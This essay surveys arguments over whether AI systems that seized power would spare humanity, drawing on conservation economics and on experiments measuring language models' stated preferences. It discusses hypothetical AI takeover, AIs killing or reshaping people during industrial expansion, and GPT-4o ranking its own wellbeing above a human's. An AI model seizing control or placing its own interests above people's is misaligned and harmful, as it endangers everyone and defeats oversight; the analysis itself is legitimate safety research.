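The commenter's second reason for doubt was that preservation may take many steps. An AI that chooses somewhat at random might occasionally pick "a preserved Earth" if a single choice were enough. If preservation takes a long series of choices, the AI could abandon it at any of them. For example, if it chose preservation with a probability of 1 per cent at each of ten independent steps, it would complete the plan one time in 10²⁰.

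By slight caring, Greenblatt meant being willing to allocate something like a billionth or a trillionth of one's resources. He denied that he was assuming diminishing returns or a taste for variety. He agreed that an AI might prefer humans to survive and still value a galaxy more, but he wouldn't count such a slight preference as caring. He also agreed that an agent interested only in the final arrangement of matter would not spare humans. But he argued that people often have other kinds of motive, since even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to get one more galaxy.

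He later put the distinction in terms of wealth. Some agents would give a billionth of their resources even after learning that they were extremely rich. Others would trade a fixed amount, and so give a smaller fraction if they turned out to be richer. He predicted the first kind, which has an income elasticity of 1. The person who buys only peaches is the second kind, a linear agent with an elasticity of 0.

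An agent can care in proportion to its wealth without having diminishing returns. Suppose it values resources *x* at *x* if humans die out and at *x*(1 + *ε*) if they survive. Each extra galaxy is worth as much as the last, but every galaxy is worth slightly more if the agent did not kill anyone to get it. The agent spares humans if (*R* − *c*)(1 + *ε*) > *R*, so an *ε* just over one billionth is enough. Greenblatt was therefore right that his position does not require diminishing returns, but it does require a preference of a particular form.

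The objector accepted that caring relative to wealth describes some human behaviour, and the behaviour of an agent whose parts bargain like a parliament, but thought it a bad fit for AI systems trained by reinforcement learning in general. A sharper reply accused Greenblatt of assuming that a superintelligence would have "human-like scope insensitivity", and called the idea "absolutely bonkers". On this view, human minds may be insensitive in this way, but a superintelligence is unlikely to be, because general scope insensitivity would badly damage its abilities.

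Greenblatt answered that a superintelligence could plausibly have preferences that were not completely linear, or that concerned more than the final arrangement of matter. He said these preferences might be very inhuman, and he did not think it obvious that every advanced mind would value cosmic resources roughly linearly.

The charge of scope insensitivity is only partly fair. An AI that could not tell 2,000 birds from 200,000, or that answered from a mental picture of one bird, would probably plan badly. But an agent with logarithmic utility can count accurately and always prefers more resources to less, though it values the billionth galaxy less than the first. It would decline some gambles that a linear agent would take, which might put it at a disadvantage against linear rivals, but this is because it wants something different, not because it reasons worse. The objection is stronger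 as a demand for evidence, since Greenblatt shows that a preference of the right form is possible and that people sometimes have one, but not that training would produce it.

A later comment described two other forms that caring might take. The AI might want to give humans a small fraction of its resources, but want the same for so many other things that humans' portion was too small to make up for the delay. Or it might look for the best use of each block of resources, rather than thinking in fractions. Humans would then be considered for each block but never chosen, as in Weitzman's ark, where the snail has some value and gets nothing. The commenter did not see why Greenblatt's version should be noticeably more likely than these.

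### Several competing agents

If several AIs share power, human survival becomes a public good among them. Their values can again be added together, and each can again free ride on the others. Suppose ten AIs would each give up at most 30 per cent of the resources needed for human survival. Together they would give up three times what is needed, but none would provide it all alone. They could agree to share the contribution. If they cannot make or enforce agreements, each will wait for the others to contribute.

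A minority can also matter again. If one of the ten AIs values human survival at 150 per cent of the cost, it will cover the full cost even if the other nine contribute nothing. But preserving humans in place also requires every other AI to leave them alone, since any one of them could kill them by boiling the oceans. If each of ten AIs independently had a 90 per cent chance of showing restraint, there would be only about a 35 per cent chance that all ten did.

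Competition can also increase what an AI gives up to keep humans alive. Greenblatt describes an industrial race in which the AIs fail to coordinate and any AI that tried to keep humans alive would lose a substantial fraction of its resources. A delay that would lose a lone AI only a billionth of its resources might make a competing AI fall behind in the race.

An indifferent AI might spare humans because someone else offers it something in return. Greenblatt thinks that aliens or other powerful agents who care about human survival might do so, in which case the small values that many agents place on human survival could add up. But these agents might want different things. One commenter suggested that some would prefer humans stored unchanged in stasis, and that an AI hoping for several offers might choose storage because it keeps more options open. Greenblatt replied that it would be rather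 surprising if the agent offering the most wanted something nearly as bad for humans as death.

### Keeping humanity but not most people

Even an AI that acted on its weak preference might save very few people. In the persistence model, a household that values whales mainly as a species gets nearly everything it wants once 300 whales are secure. An AI could value humans the same way. Suppose it values humanity's certain survival at 1 million units and each living person at half a unit, and that keeping each person alive uses resources it values at one unit.

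| People kept | Chance that humanity survives | Value to the AI | Cost | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 90% | 900,500 | 1,000 | 899,500 |
| 10,000 | 99% | 995,000 | 10,000 | 985,000 |
| 100,000 | 99.9% | 1,049,000 | 100,000 | 949,000 |
| 8 billion | 100% | 4.001 billion | 8 billion | −3.999 billion |

The best of these options for the AI is to keep 10,000 people, about one in 800,000. It cares about each person, but not enough to justify the resources needed to keep one more. If it valued humanity's survival a thousand times as much, it would do best to keep 100,000, and nearly everyone would still die. To save the rest, it would have to value each person more than the resources needed to keep them, and a stronger attachment to humanity as a species does not raise the value it places on each person.

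In *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, Levin doubts that an AI takeover would kill billions and leave the rest alive. Humans would fight back, he argues, so the AI would need a "Goldilocks-level" preference, strong enough to make it choose a more difficult, non-lethal way of disarming them but too weak to make it mind billions of deaths as a side effect. That is a good objection if the AI has the same degree of concern for everyone. But an AI that cared about humanity's persistence would not need such a finely balanced preference, because it could care a great deal that humanity survives and hardly at all about most individual people. Levin allows for something similar, since he groups extinction with an outcome in which the AI keeps a tiny fraction of humans in zoo-like conditions.

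An AI's preference for humans to persist might be satisfied without living people. Just as a few seeds in a freezer might replace a marsh plant, an AI might store paused uploads and never run them. Greenblatt counts uploads that nobody ever restarts as deaths, but expects that an AI with any motive to run them would do so, because it would take almost no resources on a cosmic scale. Another commenter wondered whether a crude imitation of humans might satisfy the AI, as a plush toy can satisfy someone who wants a pet.

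## Whether human care for other species predicts how a superintelligence would treat people

A weak preference for keeping humans alive can protect them only if the AI has that preference. Nobody has a superintelligence to examine, so both sides of this debate argue from humans, the only powerful minds they know. People could wipe out most animals, but they usually set aside a few resources for them. Whether an AI would do the same for people depends on why humans do this and how far their concern extends.

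### Christiano's argument

The AI researcher Paul Christiano made the hopeful case in 2023, in online exchanges with Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which expects superintelligence to kill everyone if companies build it with present methods. Christiano begins with people's attitude to creatures that have no power over them. Most people, he argues, care slightly about whether real cows get what they want, whereas someone who cared only about how cows look would be content with cow-shaped objects. People kill cows, but only when they gain something significant by it. Christiano thinks humanity would devote much more than a millionth of its resources to the preferences of whatever weak agents exist. He uses "kindness" to mean only this willingness to make a trivial effort.

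Commenting on Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), Christiano guessed that killing humans would increase an AI's resources by between a trillionth and a billionth. For comparison, a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year. On these figures, an AI could be a thousand to a million times less kind than people and still spare them.

Christiano took Soares and his colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky to be about 90 per cent confident that an AI's kindness would fall below a trillionth, and asked what justified this confidence. If an AI's preferences are varied and messy, like human ones, it has many chances to end up with a slightly kind one. A preference that weak would hamper the AI so little that training would hardly select against it.

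One argument that a superintelligence would not be kind is that human kindness looks like an accident. Yudkowsky lists about ten causes of it, such as the need to trade favours and the use of empathy to predict what others will do. Christiano replies that so many separate causes make kindness look less accidental, because another kind of mind would probably have some causes of its own. This is a good answer to the claim that kindness is almost impossible, but it doesn't identify anything in AI training that would produce kindness. Christiano takes more seriously the point that evolution shaped humans while they were not very clever, whereas developers continue to train an AI as it becomes more intelligent. That training could remove kindness, but only if being kind made the AI perform worse.

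Christiano still thinks an AI takeover would have about a 50 per cent chance of killing billions of people. AIs at war with each other might seize resources from humans to win. A fairly weak AI might kill people because it could not otherwise defeat them. Or an AI might have some other preference that conflicts with human survival, such as wanting to turn the Earth into a giant data centre. He considers each of these more likely than people dying because an AI is completely indifferent to them.

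### Soares's replies

Soares accepts that people would have a decent chance of an enjoyable future if an AI spent a trillionth of its resources on their preferences in exactly the right way. He doubts that it would find the right way, because he thinks there are many ways to care about weak agents and that most of them, taken to their limits, leave no living people. For example, an AI might grant people's wishes, and only the most careful people might survive the results. An AI that tried to satisfy a baby's preferences would have to decide whether to let the baby grow up.

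He also doubts that humans are kind in Christiano's sense. He might pay $5 to give every fish what it wants, but not if the same $5 could help fish develop into creatures that understand friendship. Similarly, people who met a young alien civilisation might prefer to teach it their own values. Needing few resources would not protect humans if the AI saw a slightly better use for those resources, such as making redesigned humans. An AI with vast resources could keep both kinds of human, but once it had the redesigned ones, it might no longer want the originals.

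Christiano answered that people who try to help others and find that the others hate it usually try something else. Another participant pointed out that the wish not to die is simple and deeply ingrained, so almost any attempt to learn what humans want should detect it. These replies work well against the worry that an AI would grant wishes carelessly, but less well against the worry that it would redesign people to fit its own idea of a better human. The discussion made Soares think it a little more likely that an AI would keep people and warp them instead of killing them, and he was unsure whether his confidence that people would die exceeded 90 per cent.

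Oliver Habryka, who also took part, expects kindness to change beyond recognition as a mind reflects on it. Modern people do not set aside resources for gods in the sky, and they don't feel unkind about it. An AI might come to regard "the preferences of existing humans" as an equally confused idea. But people neglect those gods because they no longer believe in them, and an AI would not doubt that humans exist. Greenblatt also found it implausible that people, after long reflection, would choose to kill everyone now alive.

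### Why a low cost is not a motive

Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), argues against the cruder claim that the solar system is so large that a superintelligence would have no use for the Earth. He imagines an AI surrounding the Sun with solar collectors. It would give up about 4.5 ten-billionths of its energy by leaving a gap for the Earth's sunlight. The same fraction of the $170 billion owned by Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods magnate, is $77, and Arnault will not send a stranger $77 just because he can afford it.

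Commenters objected that Arnault has given about $100 million to charity, which is 1.3 million times as much, so anyone who predicted that he would spare a little for the less fortunate would have been right. But Arnault chooses the causes, and few strangers could expect to receive any of the money. Yudkowsky says he means only that a rich agent will not give up even a tiny part of its wealth for a goal it has no interest in. That is correct, but it does not rebut Christiano's view that an AI probably would have a slight interest.

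The online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* also argues, in *To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, that an AI would not preserve people merely because doing so took few resources. Hardly anyone keeps a pile of 41 stones at home, though it would be easy to do, and most people do not give the nearest anthill even the sugar that would keep it well fed. Eight billion human bodies need about 800 gigawatts, and an AI would supply this only if it cared about keeping people alive more than about anything else it could do with the energy.

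The condition about the energy is easier to meet than it sounds if extra resources bring the AI strongly diminishing returns. The anthill comparison is also imperfect, because ants can live without our sugar, while people would die without sunlight. A closer parallel is a builder who pours concrete over an ant nest. Builders rarely move the ants first, which supports Yudkowsky. However, many people would hesitate if the nest held the last ants of their species, and an AI that took all the sunlight would wipe out humanity. One commenter similarly thought that Arnault would probably pay $77 to save a harmless alien species from extinction.

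Another commenter imagined a speech by a future "GPT-100". It would ask why humans deserved the Earth more than all the earlier AIs that had led to it, and point out that people had never set aside Africa for wild primates, only patches of low-value land for parks. Someone replied that the Earth probably makes up no larger a share of the planets' mass than national parks do of the Earth's land. But planets, like land, differ in value. A new AI would start on the Earth, where the book supplement suggests it could use the oceans as coolant and the rock to build space probes. For a while at least, sparing the Earth would mean giving up some of the AI's most useful property.

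### Greenblatt's estimates

In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt guesses that if misaligned AIs seized power, there would be about an 85 per cent chance that they had at least a small motivation to keep people alive. He puts the chance that a small motivation would not be enough at about 20 per cent, which gives roughly a 70 per cent chance that the motivation exists and suffices. He also sees perhaps a 30 per cent chance of a much larger motivation, worth more than a thousandth of the AIs' resources.

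Even if a superintelligence were motivated enough to protect people from industrial expansion, they might still die in the takeover, so he estimates the risk from each cause of death separately.

| Cause | Chance of human extinction | Wider toll |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | 25% chance that a large fraction of people die |
| A wish to kill or drastically alter people | 4% | 8% chance of many deaths |
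| The takeover itself, if expansion does not cause extinction | 5% | 25% of people die on average |
| All causes | 25% | 50% of people die on average |

These figures are judgements, and Greenblatt describes his notes as low-effort and very speculative. The 85 per cent includes cases in which the AI spares people because someone else, such as an alien civilisation, would reward it, so it is not an estimate of how likely an AI is to care about people. Greenblatt also counts people as dead if an AI changes them into very different people without their informed consent, which covers part of Soares's worry.

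A reader on Redwood Research's site put the chance that an AI that had taken over would care even slightly about people at no more than 10 to 15 per cent. If Greenblatt's other assumptions stay the same, the chance that a small motivation exists and is sufficient falls from about 70 per cent to about 10. The reader put the chance of such caring coming from preferences acquired in training at only 1 per cent, reasoning that developers who had instilled real concern for people would probably have prevented the takeover too. This is a serious objection, because estimates that assume a takeover are about AIs whose training has already failed. But the failure could be partial, leaving an AI that wanted power and still cared slightly about people.

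In 2026 Levin also gave a more pessimistic estimate, that about 89 per cent of people would die on average after a takeover. He expects people to fight back, and argues that nothing would limit the losses once armies, hospitals and power grids had failed. He also doubts that a rogue AI would calmly weigh human lives against galaxies. The AI systems that defy people today often seem to do so in a deluded or malicious state, and he thinks a more powerful one might kill everyone even if doing so greatly harmed itself. If so, people would not be safe just because the AI would lose little by sparing them, and neither side's calculations would describe what it did.

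### The analogy and the conservation record

Christiano's threshold of one millionth is very low. For a household with an income of $50,000, it is 5 cents a year, far less than people typically say in surveys they would pay for a single species, even after a large correction for hypothetical bias. The world also spends far more than a millionth of its output on biodiversity. Both facts support his claim that people will give up a little for weaker creatures.

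But some of this protection is self-interest. *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* gives the example of bees, which people could eradicate but protect because crops need pollinating. Humans depend on ecosystems in many ways, while a superintelligence with its own factories and power stations might not depend on humans at all. Counting all conservation as kindness therefore overstates how kind people are, which strengthens Soares and Yudkowsky's argument. Self-interest doesn't explain all conservation, though, since people protected the Iberian lynx without needing it.

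A more basic problem is that existence value is concern for a kind of thing, while Christiano's kindness is concern for what individuals want. An AI that valued humans only as a kind might keep very few of them. The evidence therefore supports Christiano on whether humanity would survive, but supports his opponents on how many people would die. The number of people would matter less if sparing them mainly delayed the AI, and by about as long for a thousand people as for eight billion.

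The bird study comes closer to testing concern for individuals, because the ducks were in no danger of extinction. People's offers to pay look like kindness, but the amounts barely changed with the number of birds saved. An AI with the same attitude might be satisfied with saving a small fraction of humanity.

Many people buy eggs from hens in crowded cages because the eggs are cheaper, although the hens would presumably prefer more space. The saving is small but much more than a millionth of a household's income, so it does not refute Christiano. It does show that people can set kindness aside for a small saving. If sparing humanity took a thousandth of an AI's resources instead of a billionth, the human example would offer little comfort.

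Human concern is also selective. *Won't AI want to keep us happy and healthy*, another answer in the book's supplement, calls the drive to preserve nature "spotty", since people rally to pandas while the giant earwig and the gastric-brooding frog die out in obscurity. Conservation projects are similarly selective. The total that people spend on weak creatures is therefore a poor guide to how any one species will fare, and an AI with some general concern for weak agents might direct it at something other than humans. On the other hand, an AI could favour humans as people favour pandas, because humans made it and fill its training data. Greenblatt warns that this prominence might also give an AI unwelcome preferences about what people should be like.

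The supplement adds that people might not preserve nature as it is even if they could. Botfly larvae feed on living animals, and with better technology people might alter the flies to cause less pain. An AI might likewise produce humans without loneliness or without music. This supports Soares's second reply. People might alter botflies to protect the flies' victims, and an AI that sympathised with the animals humans raise and kill could have a similar reason to alter humans.

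People also cause extinctions they sincerely want to prevent, mostly as a by-product of farming, fishing and building. This favours the pessimists, because industrial expansion is the main way an AI might kill people without meaning to. Greenblatt himself observes that human organisations almost never do a good job on priorities that are very minor and need very few resources. Governments, for example, have not paid even the small estimated cost of lowering the extinction risk of every known threatened species. But people often do not know what harm their purchases cause, whereas a single superintelligence would know what its machines were doing and would have no free-riding problem.

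Another danger is that if several AIs compete, those that devote no resources to people may grow faster and outnumber the rest. Greenblatt replied that an AI with a slight concern for humans could seek power first and act on its concern later. That works for goals that can be postponed, but people would have to stay alive in the meantime.

Training is the strongest reason to expect more concern for people from an AI than from a randomly chosen alien. Evolution did not select humans for kindness to cows, whereas developers train AIs on human writing and reward them for behaviour that people approve of. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* suggests that this might give AIs about as much concern for humanity as people would have for an existing civilisation of intelligent octopuses, if protecting it took almost no resources and carried no risk. The octopuses are a better comparison than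 whales because, like people, they could explain what they wanted and ask to be left alone.

The same writing also contains people's reasons for ranking themselves above animals. An AI that learned to give more weight to more intelligent or sensitive beings might conclude that its own successors mattered more than people did. Rewards for approval could also teach an AI to want the approval itself. The reader on Redwood's site thought an AI with some concern for humans left over from training would almost certainly fill its world with crude simulated people who praised it all day. Tests on current models can help show which of these attitudes training produces, but not whether those attitudes would survive in a system that no longer needed anyone's approval.

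All this evidence comes from one species with a shared evolutionary history, so the kindness of billions of people is closer to one observation than to billions. Christiano is right that even one example of a kind mind makes it hard to defend near-certainty that an AI would be indifferent to people. But the conservation record cannot justify a figure of 85 per cent, and it gives more reason to expect an AI to save some people than to save nearly all of them.

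### Keeping humans for information or future use

An AI that cared nothing for people might still keep them because they were useful. Chakrabarti (2025) updated a 2023 open letter by James Miller and three co-authors that asks future AIs to spare humanity. The letter argues that an AI will know much more later than it does when it takes power, so it should keep its options open. Bringing humanity back might take more resources than preserving it, and the restored humans would be less inclined to trust the AI. Living people could also provide data about how biological societies behave, which might help if the AI ever met another such society.

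This is an argument from quasi-option value, and it has the same limits as the marsh example. An AI that had stored human genomes and detailed brain scans might be able to learn what it wanted without living people, or to restore them with few resources. Even if it needed living people, it might need only a few thousand, and once it had learned enough it would have no further reason to keep them. *Living with AGI* proposes that an AI would keep a small group of human caretakers as a backup in case of disaster, but a commenter on the essay objected that this seems a surprisingly inefficient choice for a superintelligence.

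Thompson (2025), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, revised in June 2026, argues more formally that people's usefulness could protect them. His AI gives no weight to human welfare and wants only what people produce. If people can move to a rival AI, the first AI has to limit what it takes or they will leave. If they are trapped but the AI is patient, it takes only part of their output, because ruined people would produce less for it later. If it has no long-term stake in them, people can refuse to produce more than they need to survive unless it pays in advance. Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if the AI is short-sighted and people can neither punish it nor escape to a rival.

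These results depend on the AI having no better use for the land and energy that keep people alive. Yudkowsky accepts the economic principle of comparative advantage, which says that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. But the principle assumes that both countries continue to exist, and it does not show that people would make more from the Earth's sunlight than the AI's machines could. Soares gives the example of horses, whose numbers fell sharply after the car arrived. Those that remain are alive largely because some people like them.

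If machines could produce more than people, a more patient AI would be more likely to replace people, not less. Suppose people give the AI 40 units of output a year, and machines using the same land would produce 60. Replacing the people would use up 200 units once and gain 20 a year. An AI that discounts the future at 20 per cent a year values that gain at 100 units, so it keeps the people. A more patient AI, with a discount rate of 5 per cent, values it at 400 units and replaces them.

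Humans could also be a danger to the AI. Soares argues that people who had built one superintelligence might build another, and that killing them would be easier than watching them all forever. Carl Shulman, a researcher who largely agrees with Christiano, replied that even several AI guards for each person would use little energy compared with that person's body. His reply applies to an AI that already has a reason to keep people alive, but an AI with no such reason would save the resources needed for both the people and their guards by killing everyone.

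## Measured preferences of language models

Researchers can ask current language models, the systems behind chatbots, what rivers, pandas and strangers are worth. The answers give some evidence about whether training on human writing produces concern for others, and what form that concern takes. They are much weaker evidence about how a superintelligence would act, because they come from systems that have little power and usually had nothing at stake when they answered.

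### A river survey for six models

Alexander and Kling gave three models from Anthropic and three from OpenAI a survey that Vossler and colleagues had used to ask Americans about cleaner rivers in the Upper Mississippi, Ohio and Tennessee basins. Each model advised a four-person household how to vote on policies that would cost it a yearly tax for five years. The policies covered three levels of improvement and three areas: the household's own watershed, another watershed of the same size, and the whole region, which is about 25 times as large and includes the home. They asked each model about every policy at ten taxes from $20 to $3,000 and three household incomes, repeating each question ten times, which produced 16,200 votes in total.

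Two older models failed the most basic test, that support should fall as the tax rises. In the first round, Claude Haiku 4.5 voted yes all 600 times, even at a tax of $3,000 a year for a household earning $75,000. GPT-4o mini still voted yes 87 per cent of the time at that tax. When Alexander and Kling instead asked for the highest acceptable tax, at an income of $100,000, Haiku's median answers ranged from $575 to $1,650, so its votes did not reflect a settled value. A general tendency to answer yes could explain the votes. They always listed "No" first and have not yet tested the reverse order.

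The two newest models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, responded clearly to price, and at $3,000 their support fell to zero and 8 per cent respectively. They also passed every test of scope and income that Alexander and Kling could score. The table shows estimated willingness to pay (WTP) for a one-level improvement, in dollars a year, at an income of $75,000.

| Respondent | Another watershed | Home watershed | Whole region |
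|---|---|---|---|
| People in the original survey | $165 | $316 | $300 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | $462 | $1,155 | $1,463 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | $925 | $1,623 | $2,066 |

Both models valued the region more than the home watershed, as the scope test requires, but only by about 27 per cent for 25 times the area. That is a scope elasticity of about 0.07, near the bottom of the range for people. A reasonable preference for water near home does not fully explain so small an increase. For Claude Sonnet 5, the rest of the region adds only $308 to the value of the home watershed, although a single watershed elsewhere is worth $462 by itself. The corresponding figures for GPT-5.6 Terra are $443 and $925. The difference between the two figures is within sampling error for Claude Sonnet 5 and about two standard errors for GPT-5.6 Terra, so the models might well fail an adding-up test. The human averages suggest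 a larger failure of the same kind, though respondents' own watersheds varied in size.

Across all nine policies, Claude Sonnet 5's estimates averaged about four times the human means, and GPT-5.6 Terra's averaged about six times. Between incomes of $35,000 and $75,000, the estimates implied an income elasticity of willingness to pay of 1.0 to 2.2, whereas surveys of people usually find values below 1. With an elasticity of 2.2, a household whose income doubled would be willing to pay 4.6 times as much.

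The results do not show that the models care more about rivers than people do, because the models were advising a household on how to use its money and gave up nothing themselves. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (Reusens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) had other models choose hotel rooms for a traveller, and the implied WTP was again generally higher than a human benchmark. It rose when the traveller was on a company-paid business trip and fell when the traveller was a student on a tight budget. Models may simply be generous with other people's money. For the same reason, the high income elasticities describe what the models recommend for richer households, and do not show that a model would give away a constant share of its own resources.

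The scope test is stricter when the model acts as an adviser. A person who would pay less for a larger improvement may have an unusual preference, but an adviser who recommends paying less for a policy that delivers strictly more has made a mistake. Passing the test is less informative than failing it, as Alexander and Kling acknowledge. A model could pass by recommending a fixed share of income and reducing it for distant places, or because it had learned from economics papers what such surveys test.

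### Exchange rates and the logarithmic curve

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as a 10 per cent fall in global poverty and the gift of a kayak. They treated the utility of each outcome as a bell curve with mean *μ* and variance *σ*², so that the probability of choosing *x* over *y* is

Pr(*x* over *y*) = Φ[(*μₓ* − *μᵧ*) / √(*σₓ*² + *σᵧ*²)],

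where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The larger the model, the better such utilities predicted its choices. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples were circular, with *x* preferred to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x*.

To compare quantities of different goods, such as lives in different countries or animals of different species, they fitted the curve

*Uₓ*(*N*) = *aₓ* ln *N* + *bₓ*

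to outcomes of the form "*N* units of *X*". Two quantities are equivalent when their utilities are equal. If two goods have the same slope *a*, one unit of the first is worth exp[(*b*₁ − *b*₂)/*a*] units of the second, however many units there are. If the slopes differ, the exchange rate changes with the quantity. By this method, GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, and it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American.

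On a logarithmic curve, saving 10 animals instead of one adds as much utility as saving 10 million instead of one million. The curve cannot represent the loss of every animal, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. This makes it a poor measure of existence value, which depends on the difference between some animals and none.

Mazeika and colleagues chose the logarithmic form themselves. They report that it often fitted very well, but they dropped goods that it fitted badly, so their results are not evidence that models' preferences are logarithmic in general. The method also infers the distance between utilities from how reliably a model chooses one option over another. If a model picks 20 lives over 10 as reliably as 2,000 over 1,000, the method puts the same distance between both pairs, even if the model values every life equally.

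Asking models about gambles could distinguish these explanations. An agent with logarithmic utility would be indifferent between saving 10 lives for certain and a gamble with equal chances of saving one or 100, whereas an agent that valued every life equally would take the gamble. Mazeika and colleagues found that more capable models valued gambles closer to the average utility of the possible outcomes. This suggests that the utilities measure more than reliability, but the paper's examples concern money and elections, not numbers of lives.

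In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utilities to seven models' choices about saving people and animals. The results for Qwen3.6 Plus below show how poorly the curve can extrapolate beyond the range of the data.

| Outcome | Fitted utility |
|---|---|
| 60 humans saved | 2.71 |
| 1 human saved | 2.15 |
| 60 cockroaches saved | −1.94 |
| 2 cockroaches saved | −2.13 |
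| 1 cockroach saved | −2.49 |

Going from one to 60 individuals adds about 0.55 to the measured value for both species. A logarithmic curve through the values for one and 60 cockroaches would reach the value of one human at about a million billion cockroaches. The model was not tested on such numbers, and the curve fits poorly even at two cockroaches, where it predicts −2.40 instead of −2.13. Extrapolating it to galaxies would be no more reliable.

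Zhou and Ackerman found that, within each species, the models' fitted utility almost always rose with the number saved. But they derived the utilities from side-by-side choices, so their method resembles an internal scope test.

### Humans, pandas and cockroaches

In the same rankings, the animals that people favour, such as giant pandas, African elephants, giraffes, rhinoceroses and orcas, appear near the top, and cockroaches, jellyfish and tarantulas appear near the bottom. Two of the seven models placed saving one "artificial intelligence" among their three lowest outcomes, which fits poorly with GPT-4o's apparent preference for its own wellbeing.

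Language models value a human life at different numbers of animals, depending on the study and the model. In *Speciesism in AI*, Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues (2025) gave seven models dilemmas in which they could rescue only one of two sinking boats. The models nearly always saved one human instead of 100 dogs or 100 pigs, a stronger preference for humans than American adults or children showed. In Zhou and Ackerman's rankings, MiMo V2.5 Pro and Qwen3.6 Plus also ranked one human above 60 of any other animal, but GPT-5.4 mini ranked 60 pandas above one human. The boat dilemmas included at most 100 animals, so they don't show whether the models would save one person over any number of dogs or would choose the dogs if there were enough of them.

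Jotautaitė and colleagues also asked who should receive the only dose of a life-saving medicine, a human or a chimpanzee. People favoured the human whatever the two patients' mental abilities. When those abilities were equal, all seven models were indifferent between the two, and when the chimpanzee's were greater, five of the seven favoured the chimpanzee. A future AI that ranked beings by mental ability might not rank humans first. Jotautaitė and colleagues warn that the models may have given mental ability more weight because the questions drew attention to it. The models may also have encountered these published dilemmas in training.

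Concern for animals also varied with how people use them. Across 17 models and 1,003 statements that treated animals as existing for human use, such as praise for a pigskin jacket, the models identified 86 per cent as speciesist, or discriminatory by species, but judged only 34 per cent morally wrong. In another experiment, four models were asked to continue sentences about killing, processing or eating an animal. They complied 59 per cent of the time on average when the animal was a pig, cow or chicken, but refused 95 per cent of the time when it was a cat, dog or dolphin. This resembles people's selective concern for animals and supports the idea that models learn human attitudes, including the inconsistencies in them.

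### Changes from one task to another

Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o's utilities hardly changed when they translated the questions into other languages, rephrased them or surrounded them with unrelated computer code. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) tested a more realistic change. They gave five models the same choices to make with no stated purpose or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The 50 outcomes included saving 100 elephants, saving 100 bees and a mass extinction, which was the closest to a question about biodiversity.

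The overall order of outcomes was stable, with an average rank correlation of 0.96 between contexts, but 61 per cent of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. Animal outcomes moved most, by an average of 3.1 places, while world events such as nuclear war and mass extinction moved by 1.4. A model may therefore consistently treat a mass extinction as terrible, yet change whether it ranks elephants above bees depending on the context. All the animal outcomes involved 100 animals, so the experiment did not test whether sensitivity to numbers also depends on the task.

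Trhlik and colleagues also measured how much the ratio between two outcomes' utilities varied across the five contexts. For the median pair, the largest ratio was 2.47 times the smallest. For 5 per cent of pairs, it was more than 38 times the smallest, though ratios become erratic when one of the utilities is close to zero. The value of saving animals relative to a gift of $1 million varied by a factor of 1.58, less than for any other group of outcomes.

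Even small shifts in utility can greatly change exchange rates like those of Mazeika and colleagues, because their formula is exponential. If *a* is 0.5, the exchange rate between two goods is 10 to 1 when their values of *b* differ by 1.15, and 20 to 1 when they differ by 1.5. The finding about American and Japanese lives is therefore best understood as GPT-4o's answer to one kind of question.

### Preferences that do not motivate

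Zhou and Ackerman tested whether models work harder for outcomes they rank highly. They told each model that it was competing to write the best essay, grant abstract, incident report or translation, and that if it won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome. Each model wrote one version for an outcome from the top third of its own ranking, such as saving orcas or pandas, and another for an outcome from the bottom third. Three other models, which were not told about the sponsor, judged which version was better.

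| Comparison | Share of decided contests won by the first |
|---|---|
| High-ranked against low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Instruction to make a great effort against no such instruction | 76.8% |
| Harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.5% |

The first result is indistinguishable from chance. The models did no better work even when they could save 1,000 human lives than in a contest with nothing at stake. They were capable of better work, because simply telling them to try harder improved it. They also took the sponsor into account, since their work got worse when the cause was harmful, although Zhou and Ackerman chose harmful causes that developers had probably trained the models to resist.

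The experiment suggests that the rankings do not act as motives in this setting, though the models' values may still affect what they do in others. Zhou and Ackerman cite a 2026 study by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences predicted their advice about donations but had mixed or no effects on task performance. Giving advice about donations is much closer to ranking outcomes than writing a better essay is. The models in the experiment may also have doubted that the sponsor existed.

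Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, came closer to making models give something up. In one of their games, a model received ten tokens each round and could keep them or contribute to a common project. Each contributed token returned less than one token to the model but increased the players' combined earnings. Contributions also helped or harmed an environmental total that did not count towards anyone's earnings, so the model could have to choose between its own score, its partner's and the environment. Preferences estimated from 15 tests of social and environmental concern, ten established and five new, did not consistently predict how the models played. Their choices were not arbitrary, however, because behaviour in one game helped to predict behaviour in the others.

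These tokens could not buy anything, and in most conditions Abels and colleagues told the models what to value, including how much to care about themselves. The games therefore show how models balance assigned priorities, but are weaker evidence of what models would sacrifice without being told what to value.

### The missing test

None of these experiments tested whether a model gives up something it is already pursuing for the sake of others. The closest human equivalent is a real payment. Studies that collected real money found that people say they would pay about twice as much, on average, as they actually do. No comparable measurement exists for language models, so nobody knows how far their stated concern exceeds their willingness to act on it. The human ratio cannot be used as an estimate, because people exaggerate for reasons that may not apply to a model, such as hoping that others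 will pay.

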